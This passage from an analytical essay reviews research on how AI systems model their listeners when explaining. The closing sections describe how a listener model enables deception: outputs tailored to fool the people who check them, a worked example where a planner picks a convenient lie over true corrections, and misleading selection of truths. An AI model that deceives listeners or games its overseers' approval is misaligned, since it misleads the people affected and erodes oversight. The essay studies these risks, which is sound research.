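| Both statements | 10 / 13.5 | 11 / 14 | Both |

One statement would be enough if the system knew who was listening, but it doesn't, so it has to make both. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls an explanation conformant if it works for every listener the system considers possible. It also defines a weaker measure, robustness, as the total probability of the listeners for whom the explanation works. If there is an 80% chance that the listener is the farmer, the statement about the river has a robustness of 0.8 and the two statements together have a robustness of 1.

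If the system is unsure whether the listener holds each of k separate beliefs, there are 2^k possible listeners, so ten uncertain beliefs give 1,024. To avoid checking each one, the system builds two extreme versions of the listener's model, one in which every uncertain belief makes plans as easy as possible and one in which every uncertain belief makes them as hard as possible. If the recommended plan is optimal in the easy version and still works in the hard one, it is optimal in every version in between. This is because any better plan in one of those versions would also work in the easy version, where no plan is better than the recommended one.

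The book's example is a rescue robot whose human commander has an out-of-date picture of a damaged building. The robot is unsure about four of her beliefs, which gives sixteen possible sets of beliefs. Its conformant explanation contains three statements, one of which she already knew. Such redundant statements can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot, according to the book.

Redundant statements could also mislead. A denial usually suggests that somebody holds the belief being denied. Someone who had never thought about rebuilding the dam might hear that it needs no rebuilding and wonder who had said that it did. A long list of denials might therefore create more doubts than it removed.

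The system can avoid redundant statements by first asking a question, such as whether the listener thinks the dam would need rebuilding. If the listener says yes, it corrects that belief, and if not, it explains about the river. With two possible listeners this saves no time, because the question replaces the omitted statement. But with eight possible listeners, each making a different mistake, a conformant explanation might need eight statements. The system could instead correct the listener's mistake with one statement after asking three questions that each rule out half the remaining possibilities.

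The saving comes from learning about the listener. Once the neighbour says she thinks the dam needs rebuilding, the system has a model of a particular person's false belief, which is level 4 on the scale. The model covers only one belief, and the system could delete it after the conversation, but it uses the model to choose its next statement.

Even the original conformant explanation used information about listeners, in the form of a list of beliefs they might hold. The list describes possible listeners without identifying the one who is present, so it is more private than a personal record. However, someone has to think of each mistaken belief in advance. If nobody had told the system about the rumour that the dam would flood the school, its explanation would count as conformant but still fail the council member who believed the rumour.

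### Assuming that the listener knows nothing

A system doesn't need a list of the listener's mistakes if he is only missing information. It can assume that he knows less than he actually does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a method that treats the listener's model as a copy of the system's own with some or all of the details missing. When the listener asks why the system rejected another plan, the method looks for the smallest set of missing details that shows why that plan wouldn't work. The explanation works even if he already knew some of them.

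The book notes that false beliefs are harder to deal with. The same method can still show what is wrong with the listener's preferred plan, but he may also have a mistaken objection to the recommended one. The book suggests letting him ask about each step he thinks is impossible. This is reasonable for a robot's plan, which a person can read step by step, but it again requires the listener to ask.

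Another option is to give complete reasons. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, call an explanation monolithic if it ignores the listener and gives a smallest set of statements from which the conclusion follows. They compare this with a reconciling explanation, which starts from what the listener believes. Their logical example fits the valley well:

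```
a        groundwater feeds the river in summer
a → b    if it does, pumping groundwater lowers the river
b        pumping groundwater lowers the river

The system believes:   a,  a → b
The listener believes: not a,  a → b

Monolithic explanation of b:    a,  a → b
Reconciling explanation of b:   add a,  withdraw "not a"
```

Here the monolithic explanation includes one sentence that the farmer didn't need, and if he trusts the system enough to accept a, he will give up "not a" without being told to. Vasileiou and colleagues also don't count b as an explanation of itself, so a bare assertion can't pass for an explanation when the listener is trusting.

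The extra burden is small in this example because the chain of reasons is short. In a real planning model, the chain might contain hundreds of statements, most of which any adult knows. To decide where the chain could safely start, someone would need an idea of what adults know. Vasileiou and colleagues also address the case where a system is unsure what its listener believes. The system looks for an explanation that makes the conclusion more probable given the listener's likely beliefs, while conflicting with those beliefs as little as possible.

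### Learning from earlier listeners

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, dispense with any description of what the listener believes. They show people what a robot does, give them various messages about it and ask which of its actions still seem inexplicable. A program learns from the answers to predict whether a given message will make a given action understandable. The robot then chooses the set of messages, M, that minimises this quantity:

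```
Cost(M) + α · Σ [1 − L(step, M)]

L(step, M)   1 if the program predicts that people who have heard M
             will find the step understandable, otherwise 0
α            how much one puzzling step counts against the cost of talking
```

They tested this on 45 people recruited online, who watched a robot in a warehouse. The robot sometimes detoured to a station because it was carrying a fragile box that needed inspection. Seven people saw nothing odd in the robot's behaviour even before any explanation, and the researchers excluded their answers. With data from the other 38, the program predicted people's judgements with a score of 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a program on answers it hasn't learned from.

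The program also found a shorter explanation than ordinary model reconciliation, which would have told people both that this box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The program predicted that the message about inspection would be enough, since people would guess that the box was fragile. It couldn't have found this explanation from a record of each person's beliefs unless the record also included how people draw conclusions.

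The study is weaker evidence about people who differ from one another. Sreedharan and colleagues gave everyone the same facts at the start because they wanted to know whether similar people would react similarly enough for a program to learn from them. They assume that future users will resemble the earlier ones, and they suggest sorting people into groups and learning a separate predictor for each group. The robot would then have to work out which group a new user belonged to, which is level 2.

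A more basic limit is that the program learns to remove puzzlement. If the town's system recommended wells, neither the farmer nor anyone who shared his mistake would be puzzled, so the program would learn that such people need no explanation. Its messages also needn't be true, as Sreedharan and colleagues mention, and Chakraborti and colleagues warn that such a system may end up saying whatever users find satisfying. Designers can restrict it to true messages, but a true message that removes someone's doubts may still leave out what he needs to know.

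### Writing for a generic listener and testing the result

Medicine provides the largest body of evidence on explanations written for a whole audience. Patient decision aids are booklets, videos or websites that set out the options for a treatment or test, with the benefits and harms of each, and help patients work out what matters to them. Their developers usually consult patients while writing and then test drafts on them.

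The latest edition of the Cochrane review *Decision Aids for People Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions* (2024), by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. Patients who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge than those who had the usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.

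These are large improvements, and most of the aids produced them without representing anything about the individual reader's beliefs. Usual care normally includes a doctor, who has theory of mind, but patients generally used the aid as well as seeing the doctor, so the results don't show whether an aid alone explains better than a doctor. Even a doctor who understands people well may have only ten minutes to explain an operation. A more direct test of premise 2 would compare a fixed aid with one that corrected each reader's own mistakes, giving both groups the same amount of time.

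The results are also averages. An average rise of 12 points could still leave a few patients believing something badly wrong, which matters because premise 2 is about reliability.

The "mental models" method of risk communication looks for such mistakes before anyone writes the text. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set it out in *Risk Communication* (2002). Researchers first work with experts to draw a diagram of what influences the risk. They then interview a few dozen people, starting with very open questions to avoid suggesting answers, and compare what people say with the diagram. They survey a larger group to find out how common each gap or mistake is. The researchers then write the material, concentrating on the mistakes that would affect people's decisions, test it on readers and revise it.

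Their best-known case is radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses from the ground. Radon decays quickly, so ventilation and sealing can solve the problem, but the researchers found in interviews that some people thought it contaminated a house permanently, as long-lived radioactive waste might. Someone who believed this might see no point in testing for it. The researchers wrote brochures based on what they had learned and compared them with an official booklet from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Asked what a homeowner could do about a high level of radon, about half the readers of the official booklet didn't know or thought that nothing would help. Nearly all the readers of the new brochures knew that a contractor could fix it.

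The radon belief closely resembles the farmer's. In both cases a true report of the figures fails because people misunderstand how radon or wells work, and the mistake is common enough for interviews to find it. If researchers talked to thirty farmers in the valley, several would probably say that wells draw on separate water, and every report on wells could then explain why they don't. The conformant method most lacks a realistic list of possible mistakes and an estimate of how common each one is, and the interviews would supply both.

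This work takes months, so it suits choices that many people face in much the same form. Thousands of towns compare dams with wells, and millions of patients consider the same few operations. A powerful planner might propose something nobody had considered, with consequences no interviewer had asked about. Designers could still test a draft report on a few local people before the vote, but they would know less about which misunderstandings to look for.

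### Where the knowledge of the listener goes

All these methods use knowledge about listeners, but they store it in different places. When listeners ask questions, they hold most of the knowledge themselves, and the dialogue record stores the little that each question reveals. For a tested report, the designers gather the knowledge and build it into the text. For a conformant explanation, they put it into a list of possible listeners. Model-free reconciliation draws it from earlier users' reactions and stores it in a predictor that people may be unable to interpret as a set of beliefs.

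Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it requires the system to represent the particular listener's beliefs. These methods are most likely to fail a listener with an unusual false belief that the designers didn't anticipate and that the listener has no reason to doubt.

The system could still ask the farmer, before he chose, what he thought would happen to the river if the town drilled wells. It wouldn't need any sign that he was mistaken to choose that question, since the planner already predicts that the river is the largest difference between the options. His answer would give the system a model of one of his beliefs, on the subject where an error would harm him most.

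## What language models represent about the people they explain to

The farmer could now ask a language model about the wells, and it would probably give him a fluent explanation. Developers train such systems to predict human writing and then adjust them using people's ratings of their replies, without programming in a listener model. If language models nevertheless fit their explanations to their readers, either premise 2 is wrong or training has given them some way of representing those readers. Under premise 3, representing what a listener knows and wants amounts to modelling their understanding. Researchers can investigate both premises by examining the numbers a model computes while it answers.

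### Why training might produce a listener model

People write differently for different readers, so a program that predicts text does better if it takes the likely reader into account. If r stands for a kind of reader, the correct probability of the next word is:

```
P(word | text)  =  Σr P(r | text) · P(word | text, r)
```

Suppose 80% of people who ask about water are novices and 20% are experts. The word "head", in the hydrologist's sense, has a probability of 0.001 at some point in a reply to a novice and 0.02 in a reply to an expert. Its overall probability is 0.0048. If the person's mention of an unconfined aquifer raises the chance that they are an expert to 90%, the probability of "head" rises to 0.0181. A program that did not use this information would make worse predictions.

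The formula determines what a good predictor must output, but not how it computes that output. The predictor might estimate what kind of person is asking and use that estimate to choose every word. Or it might learn thousands of separate associations, such as that "head" often follows "aquifer". A single estimate that helps with every word is more compact, which is a reason to expect training to produce one but doesn't guarantee that it will.

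Ratings also encourage models to fit their replies to whoever seems to be asking, because people tend to prefer such replies. But raters can only reward what they notice. Someone who shares the farmer's mistake won't mark down a reply that leaves out groundwater, so ratings do little to teach a model to look for mistakes that its raters also make.

### Reading the user from inside the model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate of the user inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model write thousands of conversations in which an imaginary user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that turn a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model into a probability. On conversations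 held back from training, the best probes identified the right category 94 to 98% of the time.

To find out how much of this accuracy depends on the language model, Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) trained an ordinary classifier on the same conversations using only short sequences of words and letters. The last column below gives the results of a separate experiment in which Chen and colleagues altered the model's internal state.

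| Attribute | Probe inside the model | Wording alone | Always guessing the commonest category | Altering the state changed the reply as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% | 97% |

The wording predicts each attribute about as well as the model's internal state does, which is unsurprising because GPT-3.5 and Llama were told to write conversations that reflected the attribute. Chen and colleagues' probes became more accurate in the model's later layers, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. But later layers might only put the same cues into a form that a simple classifier can read more easily. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

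Chen and colleagues also showed the probes' readings to 19 people while they chatted with the model. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 people had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a program that called everybody an adult woman with a degree would have scored at least 82%. The result therefore seems to be weak independent support for the probes, even though these people weren't playing a role.

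The probe's wrong readings are more informative. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, apparently because the model had classed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a mistaken reading matched the model's replies, so the probe had found something related to the model's behaviour even when it was wrong about the user.

The experiment in the last column supports this more directly. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They shifted the model's internal state towards one category and then towards a contrasting one, and asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its category, which it nearly always did correctly. The shift could also change what the model presented as fact. When the state was shifted towards a user of low socioeconomic status, the model replied that there were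 no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had earlier suggested some.

Garg's objection doesn't apply to this experiment, which changes the model's internal state and leaves the wording alone. But the result doesn't show that the direction represents a kind of person. If the direction merely distinguishes talk of cheap holidays from talk of expensive ones, steering the model along it would still make it suggest cheap holidays.

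### Evidence from more natural conversations

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and about 31,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, rather than conversations written to display a user attribute.

1. Show a model the conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives each answer.
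2. Compress its internal state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original.
3. Add these numbers, through a second mapping, to the internal state of an identical copy that sees only the questions.
4. Adjust the compression and the second mapping until the copy's answers match the original's.

The copy never receives the conversation, so all its information about the user must come from the 128 numbers. Researchers can read those numbers or change them. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing them to switch the user from one category to another succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the uncompressed state and 13% for a random change of equal size. The advantage was smaller in the two other models they tested. Changing the numbers also altered free writing, such as the main character of a story or a film recommendation. Changing the intent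 that a model attributed to its user affected whether it refused the same harmful request.

The intervention was not very precise. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other attributes changed 37% of the time on average. Some of this may be reasonable, since age is evidence about education. But nobody could safely correct one entry at a time if correcting the system's record of the farmer's schooling also changed its record of his income and gender.

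They also trained probes on openly stated or stereotypical cues. These scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar text, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.72. Some earlier probes may therefore have learned to recognize when people announce who they are. Even the better scores measure agreement with what the model answers when asked about its user, not with the truth. The model might work out an answer only because it was asked.

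Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". Each conversation ended with a request for five films, and none asked the model about the user. They tested five models on 50 pairs for each of nine groups. The more a hint changed a model's internal state, the more it tended to change the films, with correlations as high as 0.87. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none of them significantly.

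The correlation was weak where the recommendations hardly changed. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the internal signal follows behaviour, but any correlation weakens when one quantity barely varies. Their better evidence is that removing the signal reduced its effect on the recommendations, often more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, the internal signals roughly added up, but the effect on the film recommendations was 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The models apparently did something more complicated than add the two adjustments together.

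*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces inferences about users to individual neurons. In its examples, a user mentions something like weightlifting, then asks for the information box from a hypothetical encyclopedia article about them. One neuron in the circuit responds to references to gender identity and pronouns. Because the task requires the model to describe the user, it can't show whether the same neurons are active when someone asks about something else, such as wells.

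### How far up the scale this goes

Age, gender, education and income are categories, so these experiments reach level 2 of the scale of listener models. A language model also gets most of level 3 without special training, because its input normally includes the conversation so far. If the farmer has already asked about cost, the model can use that question when it explains.

None of these experiments finds a representation of what a user believes about the subject being explained. Holmov and colleagues come closest, finding representations of attributes such as how much the user trusts AI. Knowing this might help the system predict whether the farmer will accept the August figure, but it wouldn't show that he thinks wells draw on separate water.

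Premise 3 therefore fails for the representations researchers have found so far. The hydrologist and the council member may both have degrees, so "college and beyond" would describe both, but only the hydrologist understands aquifers.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that hints about who is asking affect which answers Llama-3.3-70B expresses, but don't distort its internal representation of what is true. Such a model already partly separates what it represents as true from what it says. To keep the farmer's false beliefs apart from its own predictions, it would also need a second representation, of what the farmer believes.

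Apart from that 70-billion-parameter model, the studies of user attributes used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The most capable current systems may represent much more about their users, but outsiders can rarely examine those systems' internal states.

### Fitting explanations to a known audience

A system can have the right information about its listener and still explain badly. *ELI-Why* (2025) uses a set of "why" questions to test whether language models can fit their explanations to readers with different educational backgrounds. The models received the reader's educational level in their instructions, so they didn't have to infer it. In studies with human readers, GPT-4's explanations often failed to match the intended level and were not informative enough, especially for advanced learners. In automated measurements of several model families, explanations written for different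 school grades varied little in complexity.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its successors may do better. But the result shows a gap in premise 2, which covers what a system must represent but not what it must be able to do with that representation. A system told that its reader is a hydrologist could still give her a slightly longer version of the farmer's report.

More recent systems try to estimate expertise more closely. *ExPerT* (2026) uses both the wording of a question and the way the person typed it. In its examples, novices get explanations that introduce each idea after the ones it depends on, while an expert asking about molecular vibrations gets an explanation in terms of group theory. These examples show that the text changes a good deal, but not that readers understand more.

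*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes an agent that asks questions before it explains. One strategy is to ask how the parts of a system interact, because people can often list the parts without understanding the connections. This would suit the farmer well, since he can name the well, the river and the gravel, and would score highly on a vocabulary quiz. Asking him what keeps the river flowing in August might reveal that he doesn't understand how they connect.

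### Whether better theory of mind helps

If representing other people's beliefs is important for explanation, improving a model's theory of mind should make it more useful to the people it talks to. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B using four methods.

Two of the methods only add instructions. "Foresee and reflect" tells the model to work out what the user is trying to achieve and what they might ask next. "Perspective-taking" tells it to estimate what the user knows, what they may have misunderstood and what information they lack, and to fit its answer to that. The other two train the model further on stories about who knows what. One uses supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and the other uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The researchers couldn't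 apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

Most theory-of-mind tests consist of questions about characters in a story, such as where someone will look for an object that another person has moved. Gong and colleagues rewrote two of these tests in the first person and then tested the models in conversations. ChatBench turns exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics into conversations and scores the final answer. MentalChat16K scores replies to people seeking counselling. Finally, 100 people chose an emotional problem, such as a job crisis, and ranked anonymous replies from different versions of a model over three rounds.

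| Model and method | Story test (HiToM), correct | ChatBench, correct | Counselling score | Ranked first by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 49.0% | 83.2% | 7.37 | 21.9% |
| Foresee and reflect | 50.7% | 83.4% | 7.58 | 29.1% |
| Perspective-taking | 51.3% | 82.6% | 7.58 | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0% | 83.3% | 7.40 | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 33.5% | 71.4% | 7.37 | 19.2% |
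| Foresee and reflect | 38.8% | 71.0% | 7.39 | 23.8% |
| Perspective-taking | 37.5% | 69.9% | 7.49 | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 69.6% | 7.36 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | not tested | 70.8% | 7.38 | 11.3% |

No method significantly improved results on ChatBench, and fine-tuning significantly lowered Llama's physics score, by 6.6 points. Two further tests, of writing code and editing documents with a user, also showed no reliable gains. The methods helped with counselling, where GPT-4o improved on measures such as empathy and listening, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made Llama's replies significantly worse on a measure of ethics.

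The people in the final study hardly agreed on which replies were better. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. The differences in the last column may therefore be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a gain that didn't carry over. It raised Llama's score on the second story test from 61% to 81%, by far the largest improvement in the study. But it didn't improve Llama's ChatBench score, and people ranked replies from the model trained this way first least often. Story tests of this kind are evidently a poor guide to how useful a model will be in conversation.

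The study is weaker evidence that theory of mind itself doesn't help. Apart from reinforcement learning, the methods improved the HiToM scores by only two to five points, and perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores on the second test. A small improvement in a skill may have no measurable effect on anything else. Gong and colleagues also suggest that the models' theory of mind may already be good enough for most of these tasks.

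The perspective-taking results matter most for the farmer, because the method asks the model for something close to a level 4 listener model, including the listener's misunderstandings. The method didn't make the physics conversations more successful, but the users in those conversations were simulated and working through exam questions, so they had a reason to keep asking that the farmer lacks. The human part of the study covered only emotional support, so no one in it had to make a decision that depended on understanding an explanation.

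### A test of nested beliefs

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested a level 5 system, which represents what a person thinks the system knows. The system is hand-built, not a language model, so they know exactly what it represents.

A person teaches the system a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The cards have four features with three values each, which gives only 24 possible rules. After each card, the system gives feedback about what it has learned. The person ends the session when they think the system has learned the rule.

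Teachers who have a rule in mind tend to keep showing cards that fit it and forget to rule out the alternatives, so they overestimate what the system has learned. The system keeps several models of its teacher, with different degrees of this bias, and gives more weight to those that predict the cards the teacher plays. When it detects a gap between what it has learned and what the teacher seems to think it has learned, it might output a message that the teacher apparently wants it to learn that shape matters, but that the rule could still be about the cards' fill.

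Callaghan and colleagues compared this system with two others that had no model of the teacher. To make the comparison fair, these could also make two statements at a time, either when the first system would have or at random. In data from 30 people, teachers chose significantly more informative cards with the system that modelled them. They also rated its feedback more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others). But they were no more confident that it was learning, and sessions took about as long.

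The result shows that modelling nested beliefs can improve communication, at least in a small and artificial task. In that task the person teaches the system, whereas in the well example the system explains to the farmer. The teacher always knows the rule, so modelling what the teacher believes about it would add nothing. In the farmer's case, the main problem is his beliefs about the river. His belief that the system has no data on his stretch of the river is a secondary problem, and the system might resolve it by telling him what data it has, in a remark like those Callaghan's system makes.

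### Responding to cues or modelling understanding

A sceptic could accept all the evidence about user attributes and still say that language models merely respond to statistical cues, without representing what anyone understands. For example, technical words lead to technical answers, and a mention of cattle leads to an answer for farmers.

People infer what others believe from imperfect cues. A doctor who hears a patient use a medical term correctly, for example, will probably guess that the patient knows something about medicine. Calling a language model's inferences about its user "statistical" therefore does little to settle whether the model represents the user. The internal states that researchers have found summarise a whole conversation rather than just linking one word to another, and changing them affects the model's stories, recommendations and refusals. If a state tracks something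 about the user and the model uses it for many purposes, it is reasonable to say that the model represents that thing.

A system that uses shorter words for a "farmer" may be representing only a type of person. Theory of mind in the strict sense would require an internal state that marks a particular claim as something this farmer believes, separate from the system's own predictions. Nobody has yet shown that these models have such a state for their users.

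Some evidence also suggests that models rely on surface features when they try to represent an individual. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, gave language models a researcher's earlier papers and asked how that researcher would approach a new topic. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the researcher's way of thinking. Llama-3.1 scored 3.03 for sharing the researcher's basic premises when it had no papers, 2.74 with somebody else's papers, 3.02 with the researcher's own papers on other topics, and 3.55 with the researcher's papers on the same topic. The papers' topic seems to have helped it more than whose papers they were, though it did slightly better on two other measures when it had the researcher's own earlier work.

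Gu and colleagues were studying imitation, but changing the topic is also a good way to test listener models. In a successful example from Garg's analysis, probes trained to distinguish true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier based on wording did no better than chance, so the probes had learned something beyond the wording of the number statements.

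An experiment on the farmer could use the same idea. One version of him writes, "I think wells lower the river. My neighbour thinks they don't." Another writes, "My neighbour thinks wells lower the river. I think they don't." Both then ask the same question about the cost of the wells. The two statements contain the same words, so a classifier that counted single words couldn't tell them apart, but one that counted pairs of words could. The experimenters would therefore need to vary the sentences and check how well wording alone predicts the belief. They should also include beliefs that people imply without stating.

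| Test | If the model only responds to cues | If it represents the farmer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Swap who holds which belief | Both versions get much the same explanation | Only the version who is wrong gets a correction about groundwater |
| Train a probe on beliefs about wells and test it on beliefs about radon | Accuracy falls to what wording alone can achieve | The probe still detects who is mistaken |
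| Change the internal state but not the text | The tone changes, or the model's own prediction for the river does | The correction appears or disappears, and the prediction stays the same |
| Let the farmer say something that shows he now understands | The model goes on correcting him | It stops |

The third test is the most important because changing the state shows whether the model uses it when explaining. Without this test, a probe might detect a mistake in the conversation that the model makes no use of, and the correction might appear only because the model always mentions groundwater. The model's own prediction has to stay the same, since a model that adopted the farmer's mistaken belief would also be adapting to him.

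Passing all four tests would show that the model represents the farmer's belief and uses it, but not that he learns more as a result. Testing that would require a comparison like those used for patient decision aids. Real farmers would get either this model's explanation or a fixed report, then say how high the river would be in August.

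## How a model of the listener can be used to mislead

A system that represented the farmer's false belief about wells could use that belief to decide that he needs an explanation of groundwater. If its developers had trained it to get wells built, it could use the same information to decide to avoid the subject. Some researchers therefore want powerful AI systems to hold as little information about people as possible, even if that makes the systems less useful.

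### Approval as evidence

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked AI safety researchers to work more on systems that don't model people. They worried mainly about models of what people approve of or what looks good to them, which can differ from what people would want after careful thought.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a very capable system that designs the public transport for a new city. Its operators first run it on invented data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. Whether the operators should now trust it with the real city depends partly on what it has learned about them. A design that looks good is probably good if the system has no model of what people approve of, but a system with such a model may have tailored the design to the people who check it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who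 studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is no longer strong evidence of what the student knows.

The argument is easier to assess with numbers:

```
Pr(good | approved)  =  g·a / [ g·a + (1 − g)·b ]

g   the share of the system's designs that are good
a   the chance that people approve a good design
b   the chance that people approve a bad design
```

Suppose half the designs are good, and operators approve 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 75% chance of being good. If the system learns what operators look for, and as a result they approve 80% of the bad designs, that chance drops to 53%, barely above the 50% they would have without checking.

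Information about people might also improve the designs, since people will ride the buses. If it raised the share of good designs to 80%, an approved design would have an 82% chance of being good, which is higher than before. But the operators' check would account for only two percentage points of that, so they would be relying on the system having turned out well, which is what they wanted to check.

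Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a milder version of the problem affects every system. If operators reject flawed designs and keep adjusting the system until it produces a design that passes, they select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker because it happens only when someone adjusts the system, whereas a system that models its judges can select for designs that fool them every time it runs.

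They also claim that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", because a system that can predict people's mistakes needs only a small fault in its goals to start exploiting them. In a 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Garrabrant gave a reason he had come to think was stronger. He said that with enough work, inspectors might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had no hope that they could tell whether it is thinking about people in order to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on thinking about people at all would then be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

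Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he was more optimistic about detecting it. He also pointed out that judging a system's reasoning gives it a good deal of information about how people think, whereas judging only its results, such as whether the river fell as predicted, gives it little. He thinks supervising the reasoning could make systems considerably safer, but a developer who wants to keep that information out has to give up much of this supervision. Shah guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that judging the reasoning of a physics system might give it ten times as much information about people, while for a sales system the increase might be 1%. Explaining options to a town is closer to sales than to physics in this respect, so the system would already have more of the information the developer wants to keep out.

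Shah's other objection was that systems without models of people would perform much worse. A system could pursue an enormous range of goals, and each bit of information about what people want halves that range. The most useful systems will need many bits, and a system with that much information understands people well enough to model them. Developers could accept the worse performance only if they were far ahead of everyone else or if all their competitors agreed to do the same. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this and note that a transport system is for people, so even describing the task gives the system some information about people.

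The objection is more convincing for information about what people want than for information about what they believe. Without the information that people mind losing pasture, the planner won't count the loss. But only the explaining step can use the fact that the farmer is wrong about groundwater, and that fact would also help most in misleading him.

### One lie in place of two truths

Model reconciliation corrects a listener's understanding until the listener agrees with the system's choice. A small change to the method would allow it to produce lies. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* requires every correction to agree with the planner's own model. Without this rule, the planner could also use statements that contradict its model whenever these worked better.

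In one case, the system can't tell whether it is talking to the farmer or his neighbour. The true figures are 11 for the dam and 14 for the wells, where lower is better. The farmer doesn't know that wells lower the river, and the neighbour thinks the dam needs rebuilding. In the table, a listener's error is the difference between their figure for the dam and 11, plus the difference between their figure for the wells and 14.

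| What the system says | Farmer: dam / wells | Farmer's error | Neighbour: dam / wells | Neighbour's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / 7.5 | 7.5 | 16 / 14 | 5 |
| Wells lower the river, and the dam needs no rebuilding | 10 / 13.5 | 1.5 | 11 / 14 | 0 |
| Wells cost 20 | 10 / 20 | 7 | 16 / 20 | 11 |

If both listeners trust the system, the false claim that wells cost 20 makes both of them prefer the dam. An honest system needs two statements to produce the same preference. A search for the fewest statements that produce agreement would therefore choose the lie, even though it leaves the farmer almost as wrong as before and the neighbour more than twice as wrong.

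A better model of the listener would allow a smaller lie. Any figure above 16 works for both people, but if the system knew it was talking to the farmer, any figure above 10 would work. It could tell him that wells cost 12, which is less than the true cost, and he would still choose the dam. Small distortions are presumably harder to notice than large ones.

The lie would work just as well if the wells were the better option. True statements give some protection against such lies, because someone who hears enough of them will end up with the right figures. But a system can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell. To steer the farmer toward the wells, it could tell him that the dam would force the town to move a road and that power for pumping has become more expensive. Both statements are true, and the second counts against the wells, which might make the system seem fair. He would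 then count 11 against the dam and 8 against the wells.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that even an ordinary shortest explanation might count as a lie by omission, since it may stay short by relying on the listener's false beliefs. The book uses "lie" only for statements the system knows to be false.

Some untrue explanations are more objectionable than others. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complicated formula but explains the answer with a diagram. Although the robot never used the diagram, its explanation harms nobody. But if a robot broke a cup, bought a new one and said it had replaced the old one because it was dirty, most people would be furious to learn the truth.

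In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people recruited online what they thought of such behaviour. Participants imagined searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group had a human teammate, another had a robot teammate, and the third judged how a robot treated its human teammate.

In the scenario closest to model reconciliation, the teammate asks why the participant is taking a roundabout route. The true explanation requires listing every pile of rubble in the way. The participant could instead explain the route at once by falsely saying that a particular door is blocked. About 60% of the people with a robot teammate approved of this lie. Approval was weaker in the other two groups and disappeared when people in those groups heard that the teammate would probably find out.

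People were much happier with an explanation that was true but had played no part in planning the route, and only 15% of those with a human teammate objected. Opinions on misleading a teammate in general fell into two camps, with few people in the middle. Participants judged a robot that misled a person about the same way as a person who did so, and were more tolerant when the robot was misled.

These answers are a weak guide to what the farmer would accept. Nobody in the study played a person being misled, and the questions told participants that the lie helped the team. Rescuers also share a goal, while the farmer and the rest of the town may want different things. Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss doctors who withhold bad news, but they warn against applying the comparison to machines too directly. Doctor and patient both understand that the aim is to make the patient independent again,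 and people have no such understanding with machines.

### What the explainer is trying to achieve

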